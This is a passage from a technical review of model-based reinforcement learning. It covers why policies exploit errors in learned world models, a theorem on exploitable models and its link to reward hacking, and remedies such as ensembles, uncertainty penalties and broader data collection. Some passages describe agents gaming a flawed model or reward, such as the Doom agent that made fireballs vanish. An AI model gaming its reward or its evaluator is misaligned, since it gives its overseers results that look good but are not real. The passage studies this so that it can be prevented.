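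*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) called the problem model bias. Many functions fit a small dataset equally well but can differ greatly away from the data. If a planner uses only one of them, its predictions far from the data are arbitrary but "claimed with full confidence". PILCO uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that keeps a distribution over all the plausible functions, and carries the uncertainty through its long-term predictions. It learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum on a cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. But Gaussian processes are hard to scale to large datasets and images, so researchers who used neural networks needed other safeguards.

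The best-known example comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a task from the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs. The agent scored one point for each step it survived, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute of play according to the paper's longer version, *World Models* (2018). The model had learned from recordings of random play to predict a compressed version of the next image and whether the agent had died. An evolutionary search then looked for the policy that survived longest in the model. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

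Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder to find by adding randomness. Their model predicted a range of possible outcomes, and a temperature setting controlled how widely the simulation sampled from that range. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested the policies in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
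| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy was nearly perfect in the model and worse than random play in the real game. This result is striking but is poor evidence of exploitation, because the simulated monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would have scored close to 2,100 without having to find a particular error. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, because they depended on how the agent moved. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the policy scored higher in the real game than in the simulation. At higher temperatures, the simulation became too difficult to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still uses the case as an example of an agent that plays the model instead of the game.

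In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) tracked exploitation while training policies for simulated robots inside a neural network model. On Swimmer, one of the simplest of these robots, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell.

Kurutach and colleagues also explained why the usual check for overfitting, testing the model on held-out transitions, doesn't detect this problem. Those transitions come from the same past policies as the training data, so they show only whether the model is accurate on familiar behaviour, but policy training moves the agent towards situations where data are scarce. Testing the new policy in the same model doesn't help much either, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

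Their solution was to use an ensemble of networks, with one chosen at random to predict the next state at each simulated step. They stopped training the policy when it was improving in fewer than 70% of the networks. They compared a single network with ensembles of 5, 10 and 20, and larger ensembles gave better results, especially on Half Cheetah and Ant, two of the harder robots.

Using the mean or median of the ensemble's predictions didn't prevent overfitting on Half Cheetah, where performance fell later in training, but choosing a network at random for each step worked well. The squared error of the mean prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the individual predictions, so greater one-step accuracy can't explain why random choice did better than the mean. A more likely reason is that a policy gains less from one network's mistake if the next step may come from another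 network.

Both 2018 experiments used networks that are small by current standards, and neither agent was strictly Dyna-style. Neither trained a Q-function, so exploitation can't simply be a side effect of bootstrapping. But both relied on long rollouts, up to 2,100 steps in Doom and 100 or 200 for the robots. MBPO's rollouts can be a single step, so the results don't show how much exploitation contributes to its failures. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) mentions that planners on real robots have also exploited a learned model.

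### Why almost any imperfect model is exploitable

More data and larger networks make models more accurate, but a recent theorem implies that accuracy short of perfection rarely removes the possibility of exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), published in May, defines exploitation in terms of how the model ranks policies. Let $\eta[\pi]$ be a policy's expected return in the environment and $\hat\eta[\pi]$ its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

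$$\eta[\pi] > \eta[\pi'] \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\eta[\pi'] > \hat\eta[\pi]$$

The size of the errors doesn't matter in this definition. A model that halves every return isn't exploitable, because it still ranks all policies correctly, but a model with tiny errors is exploitable if it reverses the order of two almost equally good policies.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a policy is a list of action probabilities for each state. A set of policies is open if, for every policy in it, any small enough change to those probabilities gives another policy in the set. For example, the set of all policies that give every action a nonzero probability in every state is open. On any set that contains an open set, an imperfect model is unexploitable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the environment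 does, or if the model or the environment gives every policy the same return.

The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect the real return and the predicted return. Suppose increasing one action probability by $x$ and another by $y$ changes the real return by $x$, while the model predicts a change of $x + 0.1y$. The model is right about the effect of the first probability and only slightly wrong about the second. But with $x = -0.001$ and $y = 0.02$, the real return falls by 0.001 and the predicted return rises by 0.001, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair.

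Such a change exists whenever the directions of steepest improvement in the model and the environment differ even slightly. It can be avoided only if the two directions match throughout the open set. The paper proves that the two rankings are then identical for all policies. The result extends beyond the open set because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

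The theorem still holds if the agent can choose only among policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin, or only among nearly deterministic policies.

### Where the comparison with reward hacking fails

The definition is based on work on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but does badly by the standard they had in mind. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking as a reversal in how two reward functions rank policies in a fixed environment. They proved that it is almost unavoidable on policy sets that contain an open set, and their result is a special case of the 2026 theorem.

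Any case of model exploitation also has a counterpart in reward hacking. In a reversed pair, $\pi$ is better in the real environment but $\pi'$ scores higher in the model. We can define a new reward for each state and action, equal to how much more often $\pi'$ visits it than $\pi$ does in the real environment, with later visits discounted. $\pi'$ then scores higher than $\pi$ under the new reward but lower under the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

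The reverse isn't always possible. Suppose one reward function rewards action 1 in every state and another rewards action 2. Always taking action 1 is the best policy under the first function and the worst under the second, while always taking action 2 is the opposite, so the rewards are hackable. But the environment's transitions don't affect either policy's return, so no error in predicting them can reverse the ranking.

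The mathematics differs because a policy's return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. Transition probabilities must also be nonnegative and add up to 1, while rewards can take any value.

Skalse and colleagues showed that when an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, the true reward always has a useful imperfect substitute. Such a substitute ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, for instance by treating two of them as equal. The 2026 paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof needs, and shows that no such guarantee holds for transition models. It presents this as bad news for safety, but its counterexample is less worrying than that suggests. The counterexample has three policies: one earns a reward at every step, one earns it in only one of two states, and one never earns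 it. Every possible model ranks them in that order, so no imperfect substitute of the required kind exists, but no model of this task can be exploited with those policies either.

### How long a horizon is safe

Many reversed pairs are harmless because the two policies are almost equally good. The paper therefore also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the environment and the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model.

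Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. Exploitation beyond the tolerance is impossible if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's upper bound, $B$, on the error in a policy's return. For a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ in both directions, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Each error is at most $B$, so $B$ must be greater than $\varepsilon$. The safe horizon is the length at which $B$ equals $\varepsilon$.

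When $\varepsilon = 1$, which is the most the agent can earn in a single step, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101.

| Largest model error $\delta$ | Safe horizon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Safe horizon, $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 106 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 322 |

At MBPO's usual effective horizon of 100, the model would have to misplace at most about one part in 10,000 of the probability, in every state and for every action, to rule out reversals worth more than one step's reward. If reversals worth up to a tenth of the highest possible return are acceptable, the limit rises to about one part in 900. For small errors, doubling the horizon requires a model about four times as accurate.

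Longer horizons are not safe in general, as a two-state example shows. The agent earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second, which it can never leave. In the real environment, action A always keeps the agent in the first state, while action B has a 1% chance of sending it to the second. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, always choosing A is worth 100 in the real environment and always choosing B is worth about 50. The model reverses these values, although each of its predictions misplaces at most 1% of the probability.

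Most errors do less damage than this. The paper also examines two exploitable models of a three-state environment with a discount of 0.9 and a maximum return of 10. The largest reversals it finds are 0.66 in the first model and 4.35 in the second, while the theorem allows up to 8.79 and 8.52.

The results have other limits as explanations of why agents fail in practice. They cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, whereas a simulated robot's joint angles and torques are continuous. The safe horizon also depends on the model's worst error anywhere, which can't be measured by testing on held-out data. The open-set condition may also fail for a neural network policy, because a network with fewer weights than there are action probabilities to set has a range of possible policies that can't contain an open set.

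The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but training may not find it. Both policies in the pair may be mediocre, while the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. The optimiser's curse is a reason to expect training to favour overrated policies, but experiments are needed to show how often this causes serious failures.

### Pessimism about uncertain predictions

If the policy exploits errors where data are scarce, one remedy is to make those regions unattractive. Researchers have developed this idea mostly for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect new experience to correct its model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to this setting by subtracting a penalty from each predicted reward:

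$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ measures the model's uncertainty about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The theory behind the penalty starts from an exact expression for how much the model overrates a policy when its rewards are correct:

$$\hat\eta[\pi] - \eta[\pi] = \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(\hat s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_{t+1})\right]$$

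The policy is rolled out in the model. At each step, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the state the model predicts, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the environment would have produced from the same state and action, and $V^\pi$ gives the real value of each. The errors that matter are therefore those along the policy's rollout in the model, wherever the original data came from.

If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in size, the overrating at each step is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the share of probability that the model misplaces. If $u$ is at least that share and $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the penalised return in the model is never higher than the real return. Improving the penalised return then raises a guaranteed minimum for the real return, and the policy can no longer gain by exploiting errors.

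The penalty required for the guarantee is too large to use in practice. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so a 1% error incurs a penalty of 0.99 per step, nearly the maximum reward. Researchers instead tune $\lambda$ and replace $u$ with an estimate. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty in such methods as typically a measure of disagreement between the networks, but the predicted standard deviation also includes randomness in the environment, so MOPO can penalise an action whose results are random but well understood.

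*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter form of pessimism. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and a pair counts as known only if the model's error on it is guaranteed to be below a threshold. Any unknown pair sends the agent to an absorbing state called HALT, where it receives a negative reward at every step forever. In the paper's analysis this reward is the lowest possible, so no policy could earn less than the agent does in HALT. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version treats a pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two networks' predictions exceeds the threshold.

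This protects the agent but also keeps it from using anything valuable in the unknown region. Kidambi and colleagues' bound on the loss includes a term that depends on how soon the best policy would enter that region. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the term is about 73 if the best policy enters after 100 steps, but only 1.3 if it enters after 500. Yu and colleagues argued that a gradual penalty has an advantage here because it lets the agent take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states.

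MOPO improved on earlier results on D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets. On a separate set of benchmark tasks, MOReL had the best score in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with five for the best earlier algorithm. But even without a penalty, MBPO learned much better than SAC on the two offline tasks where Yu and colleagues compared them, and so did a version of MBPO without an ensemble. Exploitation should be at its worst offline, because no new data correct the model, yet it didn't cancel out the benefit of having a model. SAC is a weak comparison, though, because it performs poorly offline for separate reasons.

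Too much caution also hurts performance. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it. Its penalty is still used, for example in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which combines it with PPO, a model-free algorithm, to train policies for real robots.

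Another approach is to stop or discard uncertain rollouts. M2AC and MACURA, two successors to MBPO, do this in online learning. The effect depends on what value the agent assigns at the stopping point. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout at an uncertain transition and counts all later reward as zero, which is equivalent to MOReL's absorbing state without the additional penalty. That is pessimistic only if the agent could otherwise expect a positive return. If the agent instead leaves the uncertain transition out of its training data, it gets no signal that the action is bad, and the critic's estimate for that action depends on how it generalises from others.

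For an agent that is still collecting data, pessimism also conflicts with exploration. New experience would improve the model most in uncertain regions, which is why Sutton's exploration bonus rewarded the agent for trying neglected actions. Kurutach and colleagues found signs of this conflict when they stopped each round of policy training according to the policy's real performance, which an agent normally couldn't know. This rule wasn't the best one because it was too cautious and left the model with worse training data.

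### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Ensembles detect an error only if their members disagree about it. In Kurutach and colleagues' experiments, all the networks had the same design and trained on the same data, differing only in their initial weights and the order of the training batches. MBPO also gives each network its own random resample, but no resample contains an action the agent has never tried. If all the networks extrapolate in the same wrong way, a penalty based on their disagreement is close to zero. MOPO's guarantee does not hold in this case, because it requires $u$ to be at least as large as the true error.

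Errors shared by all the networks limit the benefit of a larger ensemble, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each network's error in an action's value has a standard deviation of 1, and half of the variance is common to all the networks. If the agent picks the best-looking of ten equally good actions, a single network overrates that action by 1.54 on average. Averaging the estimates of seven networks reduces this to 1.16, but even an unlimited number would reduce it only to 1.09. The remaining 1.09 comes from the shared error, which disagreement between the networks doesn't reveal.

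With an uncertainty penalty, the policy scores best where the predicted reward is high and the measured uncertainty is low. Confident errors shared across models meet both conditions, so optimisation can make the problem worse by steering the policy towards them. Ha and Schmidhuber had already warned that Bayesian models such as PILCO reduce exploitation but do not fully solve it.

Errors can also persist from one step to the next. Schneider's planner treated them as independent, although Schneider acknowledged that a smooth model's errors at neighbouring points are highly correlated. PILCO also assumes independence, and choosing a new network at every step has a similar effect. If ten successive errors each have a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 3.2 when they are independent and 10 when they are identical. A method that assumes independence can therefore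 greatly underestimate the uncertainty of a long rollout, even if its estimate of the uncertainty at each step is correct.

These objections concern how well the remedies detect model errors. It is also uncertain whether the remedies work by preventing exploitation, since later experiments with perfect models suggest another reason why penalties help.

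## The case that the agent's data are too narrow

Policies exploit a model mostly where data are scarce, and the agent's behaviour determines where that is. Some researchers therefore attribute the failures of Dyna-style agents to how these agents collect data. In their view, the model and the critic stay wrong because the agent has stopped collecting the data that would correct them.

### How a better policy produces narrower data

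At the start of training, the agent acts almost at random. A simulated robot stumbles and falls in many different ways, so its data cover a wide range of states and actions, few of them useful. As the policy improves, the agent repeats the actions that earn reward. Once the robot can run, each stride is much like the one before, so a thousand new transitions may amount to a few dozen near-copies of the same stride.

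These near-copies then fill the replay buffer. The model and critic train on random batches from it, so common situations influence them far more than rare ones. If the agent acted randomly for the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps, a batch of 256 transitions contains only about 13 from that period. MBPO's buffer is large enough to keep the early data for the whole run, but their share shrinks with every step.

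Policy training then moves towards actions with higher estimated values, which the agent has often seldom tried. SAC's built-in randomness gives limited protection, because it only varies each torque around a preferred value. Suppose a robot has six joints whose torques follow independent normal distributions. The chance that all six are more than one standard deviation above their preferred values at the same step is about 1 in 63,000. Policy training can easily shift all six together. The model must then predict the result of this coordinated movement, and the critic must estimate its value, from almost no examples.

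Researchers disagree about whether the model needs broader data. Some want it to concentrate on data from the current policy, since that policy chooses the actions in every rollout. Others want broader data, since an agent can't tell whether an alternative is better if it has no experience of it. The two aims conflict because a network of limited size can't fit everything equally well, and a real step used to try an unpromising action can't also provide data about a promising one.

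### Why an agent needs both kinds of data

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued theoretically that both kinds of data are necessary. They considered agents that learn a model, find a near-optimal policy for it, and then use that policy in the real system.

Suppose all the data come from one fixed exploration distribution, such as recordings of an expert. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the share of probability that the model misplaces, averaged over those data. Then the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of any other policy $\pi'$ by at most

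$$\eta[\pi'] - \eta[\hat\pi] \le \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\left(c_{\hat\pi} + c_{\pi'}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how far $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi'$ inside the model. The coverage factor $c_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. The remaining terms come from applying the simulation lemma again, this time to two policies.

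The factor $c_{\hat\pi}$ is the problem, because nobody knows in advance which states the learned policy will visit. Suppose a model is always wrong in a region that makes up 0.1% of the data and perfect everywhere else. Its average error on the data is only 0.1%. But if the model predicts high returns in that region, the learned policy may spend half its time there. Then $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 500, and half of the model's predictions along the policy's path are wrong.

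Ross and Bagnell's solution is to collect data in rounds. In each round, half of the new transitions come from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy in the real system. The agent adds them to everything collected so far, refits its model, and computes a new policy. Any state and action that the current policy visits then appears in that round's data at least half as often as the policy visits it. The model's average error on the policy's own behaviour can therefore be at most twice its average error on the mixture, and $c_{\hat\pi}$ disappears from the bound:

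$$\eta[\pi'] - \eta[\hat\pi] \le \bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{2\gamma\,\bar\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,c_{\pi'}$$

The bars denote averages over the rounds, with each model tested on the data collected after it was fitted.

The guarantee still requires the exploration data to cover what a good policy does, or $c_{\pi'}$ will be large. The model class must contain a model that fits all the collected data well, and the method of updating the model must do nearly as well over time as the best single model chosen in hindsight. The agent must also plan well in every round. Even then, the guarantee covers the best policy found in any round, or a random mixture of the policies from each round, but not necessarily the last policy.

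Ross and Bagnell tested mixed sampling on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state, using linear models. They tried three kinds of exploration data: an expert's flights, the same flights with noise added to the controls, and noisy points along the desired path. The task was to hover, with delayed controls in one version and without them in the other. Mixed sampling eventually worked well with all three kinds of data on both versions. A method that used only exploration data worked well with just one kind on each version.

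Ross and Bagnell also tested a method from 2005 that collected data with the expert in the first round and with only the current policy afterwards. It improved on its first policy and then levelled off, which they attribute to the lack of further expert data. With 100 transitions per round, the expert's share had fallen to 2% by round 50, so a model could fit the full dataset well even if it fit the expert's data poorly. MBPO is closer to this method than to the mixed one, because all its later real data come from the current policy. But MBPO's neural networks can represent far more than linear models can, so a small share of varied data may help them more.

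### Learning from another agent's experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) showed in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* how much an agent depends on producing its own data. Their design followed a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement learned to see properly.

In the "tandem" version, two identical Q-learning agents with different initial weights play Atari games. The active agent chooses all the actions during training. The passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order but acts only in tests. The active agent learned normally, while the passive one generally failed. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states the active agent visited, on average over 57 games.

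This is probably because the active agent rarely takes actions it rates poorly. The data therefore contain little information about those actions, and each network extrapolates their values in its own way. The active agent corrects its own overestimates by trying the actions it overrates. But it has no reason to try actions that only the passive agent overrates, so the passive agent's estimates stay wrong.

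In a second experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues removed the difference in starting weights by training one agent, copying it, and freezing the original. The copy then continued to train on data from the frozen original. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance soon collapsed. The data came from a good policy, but they included too few alternative actions to correct the copy's estimates of their values.

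Several controls narrowed down the cause.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped targets taken from the active agent | Overestimation vanished, but most of the performance gap remained |
| More random actions by the active agent | Came closer to the active agent's score |
| Larger replay buffer | Failed more slowly |
| More updates on the same data | Did worse |
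| 10–20% of its data from its own play | Gap shrank substantially |
| Half of its data from its own play | Gap disappeared |

The copied agent failed even when it learned from complete observed returns, without bootstrapping, so bootstrapping amplified the errors but didn't create them. The experiments suggest that the errors came from the network extrapolating badly from data with poor coverage.

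None of these agents had a learned model, so the results bear on Dyna-style agents only indirectly. A Dyna-style agent does act for itself, and its mistakes eventually produce corrective data. Its synthetic data can't correct the model's errors, because the model predicts the outcomes, even though the data include the current policy's actions and so resemble the remedy in the last row of the table.

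The 10–20% figure doesn't apply to MBPO's batches, which are 5% real data. MBPO collects all of its real data itself, whereas the rest of the passive agent's data came from another agent.

### Fitting the model to the current policy

MBPO trains its model on data from every policy the agent has had, but uses it to predict the results of only the latest one. In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) found that the model's error was higher on 1,000 fresh transitions from the current policy than on data from all past policies. Their plots showed little overlap between the states and actions visited at different stages of training.

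PDML samples the model's training data unevenly. It measures how differently each past policy would act from the current one in the stored states, and gives more weight to data from similar policies. The current policy's data get the most weight, but they can't get all of it because each policy acts for only 250 steps before the next one replaces it, and 250 transitions are too few to learn a robot's dynamics.

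This roughly halved the error on new data from Walker2d, a two-legged simulated robot, after 100,000 steps, from 0.302 to 0.134. On HalfCheetah the error fell from 0.241 to 0.127. The returns also rose:

| Task | MBPO | MBPO favouring recent data | MBPO with PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

The middle column shows the best of four versions that reduced the weight of older policies at a fixed rate. On Humanoid, that version achieved about 60% of PDML's improvement, which means much of the benefit there came just from favoring recent policies.

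Wang and colleagues also checked whether MBPO's model had not trained for long enough. They paused training at several points and trained the model to convergence on all the stored data. They concluded that this made little difference, but on Walker2d it reduced the error by 44% at 80,000 steps, though by only 7% at 20,000 and 10% at 100,000. Undertraining therefore explains part of the gap in error between MBPO and PDML, but PDML's error was still the lowest at every checkpoint. PDML's weights also determine where rollouts start, so its higher returns may not come entirely from a better model.

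The method makes the model more accurate near the current policy by giving up some accuracy elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may do badly on tasks that require a lot of exploration. None of the three tasks in the table tests this, because the robot gets more reward for moving even slightly faster, so the agent can improve in small steps.

Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the model's predictions instead of changing its training data. They started by separating two kinds of error. If an agent replaces policy $\pi$ with $\pi'$ after training in the model, its real improvement is at least

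$$\underbrace{\hat\eta[\pi'] - \hat\eta[\pi]}_{\text{improvement in the model}} - \underbrace{\left|\eta[\pi'] - \hat\eta[\pi']\right|}_{\text{error on the new policy}} - \underbrace{\left|\eta[\pi] - \hat\eta[\pi]\right|}_{\text{error on the old policy}}$$

The agent has real data from the old policy, so it needn't rely on the model for what that policy does. It needs the model only to predict what changes when the action changes. Let $\hat f$ be the model's average prediction, and let $(s, a, s')$ be a recorded transition. For a different state $\tilde s$ and action $\tilde a$ at the same point in the task, the corrected prediction is

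$$s' + \hat f(\tilde s, \tilde a) - \hat f(s, a)$$

Suppose a robot's speed after a recorded step was 1.3. The model predicts 1.5 for the recorded action and 1.6 for a slightly larger torque. The corrected prediction for the larger torque is $1.3 + 1.6 - 1.5 = 1.4$. The model's constant error of 0.2 cancels, leaving only its estimate of the effect of the extra torque. If the agent repeats the recorded actions from the same starting state, the corrected rollout reproduces the real one exactly, however bad the model is.

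Fröhlich and colleagues compared the corrected agent with a variant of MBPO that trained its policy on synthetic data alone, using ten-step rollouts. On four standard robot tasks the difference was marginal. On versions of the same tasks built with PyBullet, a different physics simulator, the MBPO variant learned little or nothing while the corrected agent learned good policies. The PyBullet tasks start from much more varied positions, which may be part of the reason. On a pole-balancing task, the MBPO variant succeeded when the state contained the pole's angle but failed when it contained the angle's sine and cosine instead. The corrected agent succeeded in both cases.

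The correction is useful only near recorded behaviour. If the new policy differs greatly from the old one, the model's error on the recorded step is a poor predictor of its error on the new step. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore limit the method to policies that change slowly, and say it doesn't suit agents that explore widely.

They also found a sign that synthetic data can be too narrow. When they varied only the length of the rollouts on HalfCheetah, keeping the number of synthetic transitions fixed, single-step rollouts gave worse results than rollouts of five or ten steps. They attributed this to a lack of diversity. The result conflicts with Janner and colleagues' finding that single steps are often enough. The correction may explain the difference, because it keeps longer rollouts realistic.

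### When the model stops learning from new data

Varied data don't help a network that can no longer learn from them. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents tend to overfit their earliest experience and then learn too little from later experience. Performance improved when they periodically reset part of the agent's networks but kept its data.

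Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, tested whether the critic and policy overfit in MBPO. On Hopper, resetting both helped SAC when it made 32 updates per step, but made MBPO worse. MBPO also kept improving as the number of agent updates rose to 80 per step. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the large, noisy supply of synthetic data protects the critic and policy from overfitting, while the model lacks this protection because it trains only on real data.

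They then varied how often the model trains, which by default is once every 250 real steps. In some runs they also reset the last two layers of every network in the model every 20,000 steps. Each table entry gives the average return without resets, then with them.

| Model training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10,893 / 10,024 | 3,455 / 3,588 | 3,812 / 3,612 | 4,012 / 3,123 |
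| 2 times as often | 11,093 / 10,937 | 3,345 / 3,643 | 4,133 / 3,910 | 4,452 / 3,904 |
| 5 times as often | 11,783 / 11,393 | 2,374 / 3,781 | 3,997 / 4,128 | 3,546 / 4,321 |
| 10 times as often | 11,847 / 11,748 | 2,631 / 3,123 | 2,398 / 3,266 | 3,135 / 4,104 |

Frequent training lowered the performance of the agent without resets on three of the four tasks, and resets restored much of what was lost. With only five runs per entry, many of these differences are uncertain. The clearest are on Humanoid, where resets improved performance at ten times the default training frequency but reduced it at the default.

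However, overfitting is a poor explanation for MBPO's failures at its usual settings. Doubling the default rate improved the agent without resets on three tasks, which suggests that the model was, if anything, slightly undertrained. When each agent uses its best rate for each task, resets help only on Hopper.

Another of Qiao and colleagues' experiments tested whether the data or the learning was at fault. They filled a new agent's replay buffer at the start with data from the weak policy that resulted from training the model ten times as often. The new agent learned faster, reached a higher return and had a more accurate model than an agent that trained its model just as often but started with data from random actions. Even the weak policy's data were good enough to learn from, so the original agent's model had failed to make use of them. Because the comparison was with random actions, the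 experiment doesn't show that the weak policy's data were as good as a strong policy's.

*Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio* (Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard, 2023) automatically adjusts how often the agent trains its model. The method sets aside a little real experience for testing the model. If the model's error on this held-out data has fallen since the last test, the method raises the training rate by a factor of 1.3. If the error has risen, it lowers the rate by the same factor. The paper applies this method to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from images and trains its policy entirely on data generated by its model.

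On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps each, the method raised the average score by roughly 300%, excluding the best and worst quarters of runs. It did so mainly by training more often, averaging one update every 3.9 steps instead of the default of one every 16. When Dorka and colleagues tried fixed rates, scores improved as updates became more frequent, up to one every 2 steps, but fell with one at every step. Too much training was therefore harmful, but the default rate was far below that level. On ten robot tasks, the method averaged one update every 5.8 steps, close to the default of 5, and still did better than the default, so the timing of the updates also matters.

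Kurutach and colleagues' objection to held-out tests applies here too: the method can detect overfitting, but not errors about behaviour the agent hasn't tried.

### When a planner collects the data

In some agents, such as TD-MPC2, the policy that the critic evaluates hardly ever acts. TD-MPC2 uses its model to choose actions, not to generate training data, so it isn't Dyna-style. Before each step, a planner simulates many short sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and uses the critic to estimate the return after the last action. The agent then takes the first action of the best sequence. It also trains a policy, which provides candidate actions for the planner and the next action in the critic's bootstrapped targets.

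The replay buffer contains the planner's actions, while the critic must estimate the return of the learned policy. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TD-M(PC)²* that this removes the usual correction for overrated actions. If the learned policy favours an action because the critic overrates it, the planner may choose another because its simulation predicts a poor return. The agent behaves well, but the buffer never receives the data that would correct the critic's estimate.

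They illustrate this with a small graph that has two endings, one of which the critic overrates. A planner that looks one step ahead always reaches the better ending when it starts on the left, so it never visits the overrated one and never corrects the error. When it starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse ending. An agent that followed its critic without planning would have gone to the overrated ending at once and corrected the estimate.

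Lin and colleagues measured the problem in TD-MPC2 by running the learned policy without the planner for 100 episodes and comparing its average return with the critic's estimate.

| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The last estimate is more than 22 times the true value. The errors are larger on tasks with more action dimensions, where a buffer can cover only a tiny part of the actions the policy might take. But four tasks are too few to show that poor coverage is the cause, and percentage errors also become large when the policy's true return is low, as it probably is on the hardest tasks.

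Lin and colleagues penalise the learned policy for choosing actions that the planner was unlikely to take, so the critic has to evaluate fewer unfamiliar actions. This fits the policy to the data instead of broadening the data, as methods for learning from a fixed dataset often do. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) reports returns for TD-MPC2 and the constrained version on 17 tasks, and the constrained version had the higher average on 16. On one humanoid running task its return was 852, against 196 for TD-MPC2. These results are strong evidence that the mismatch between the policy and the data matters, though the constraint may also help by giving the planner better suggestions.

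The exception was the harder of two balancing tasks, where the constrained agent scored 98 and TD-MPC2 scored 102. Boyalakuntla and colleagues argue that aligning the policy with the planner fixes only one part of the loop. They keep the constraint and make three changes. The critic's targets include more observed rewards before bootstrapping, the planner relies less on final values when several critics disagree about them, and the policy imitates the planner more closely in episodes that went well. The return on the harder balancing task rose to 387, with a standard deviation of 255 between runs, but the return on the running task fell from 852 to 658.

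## The case that the value function is at fault

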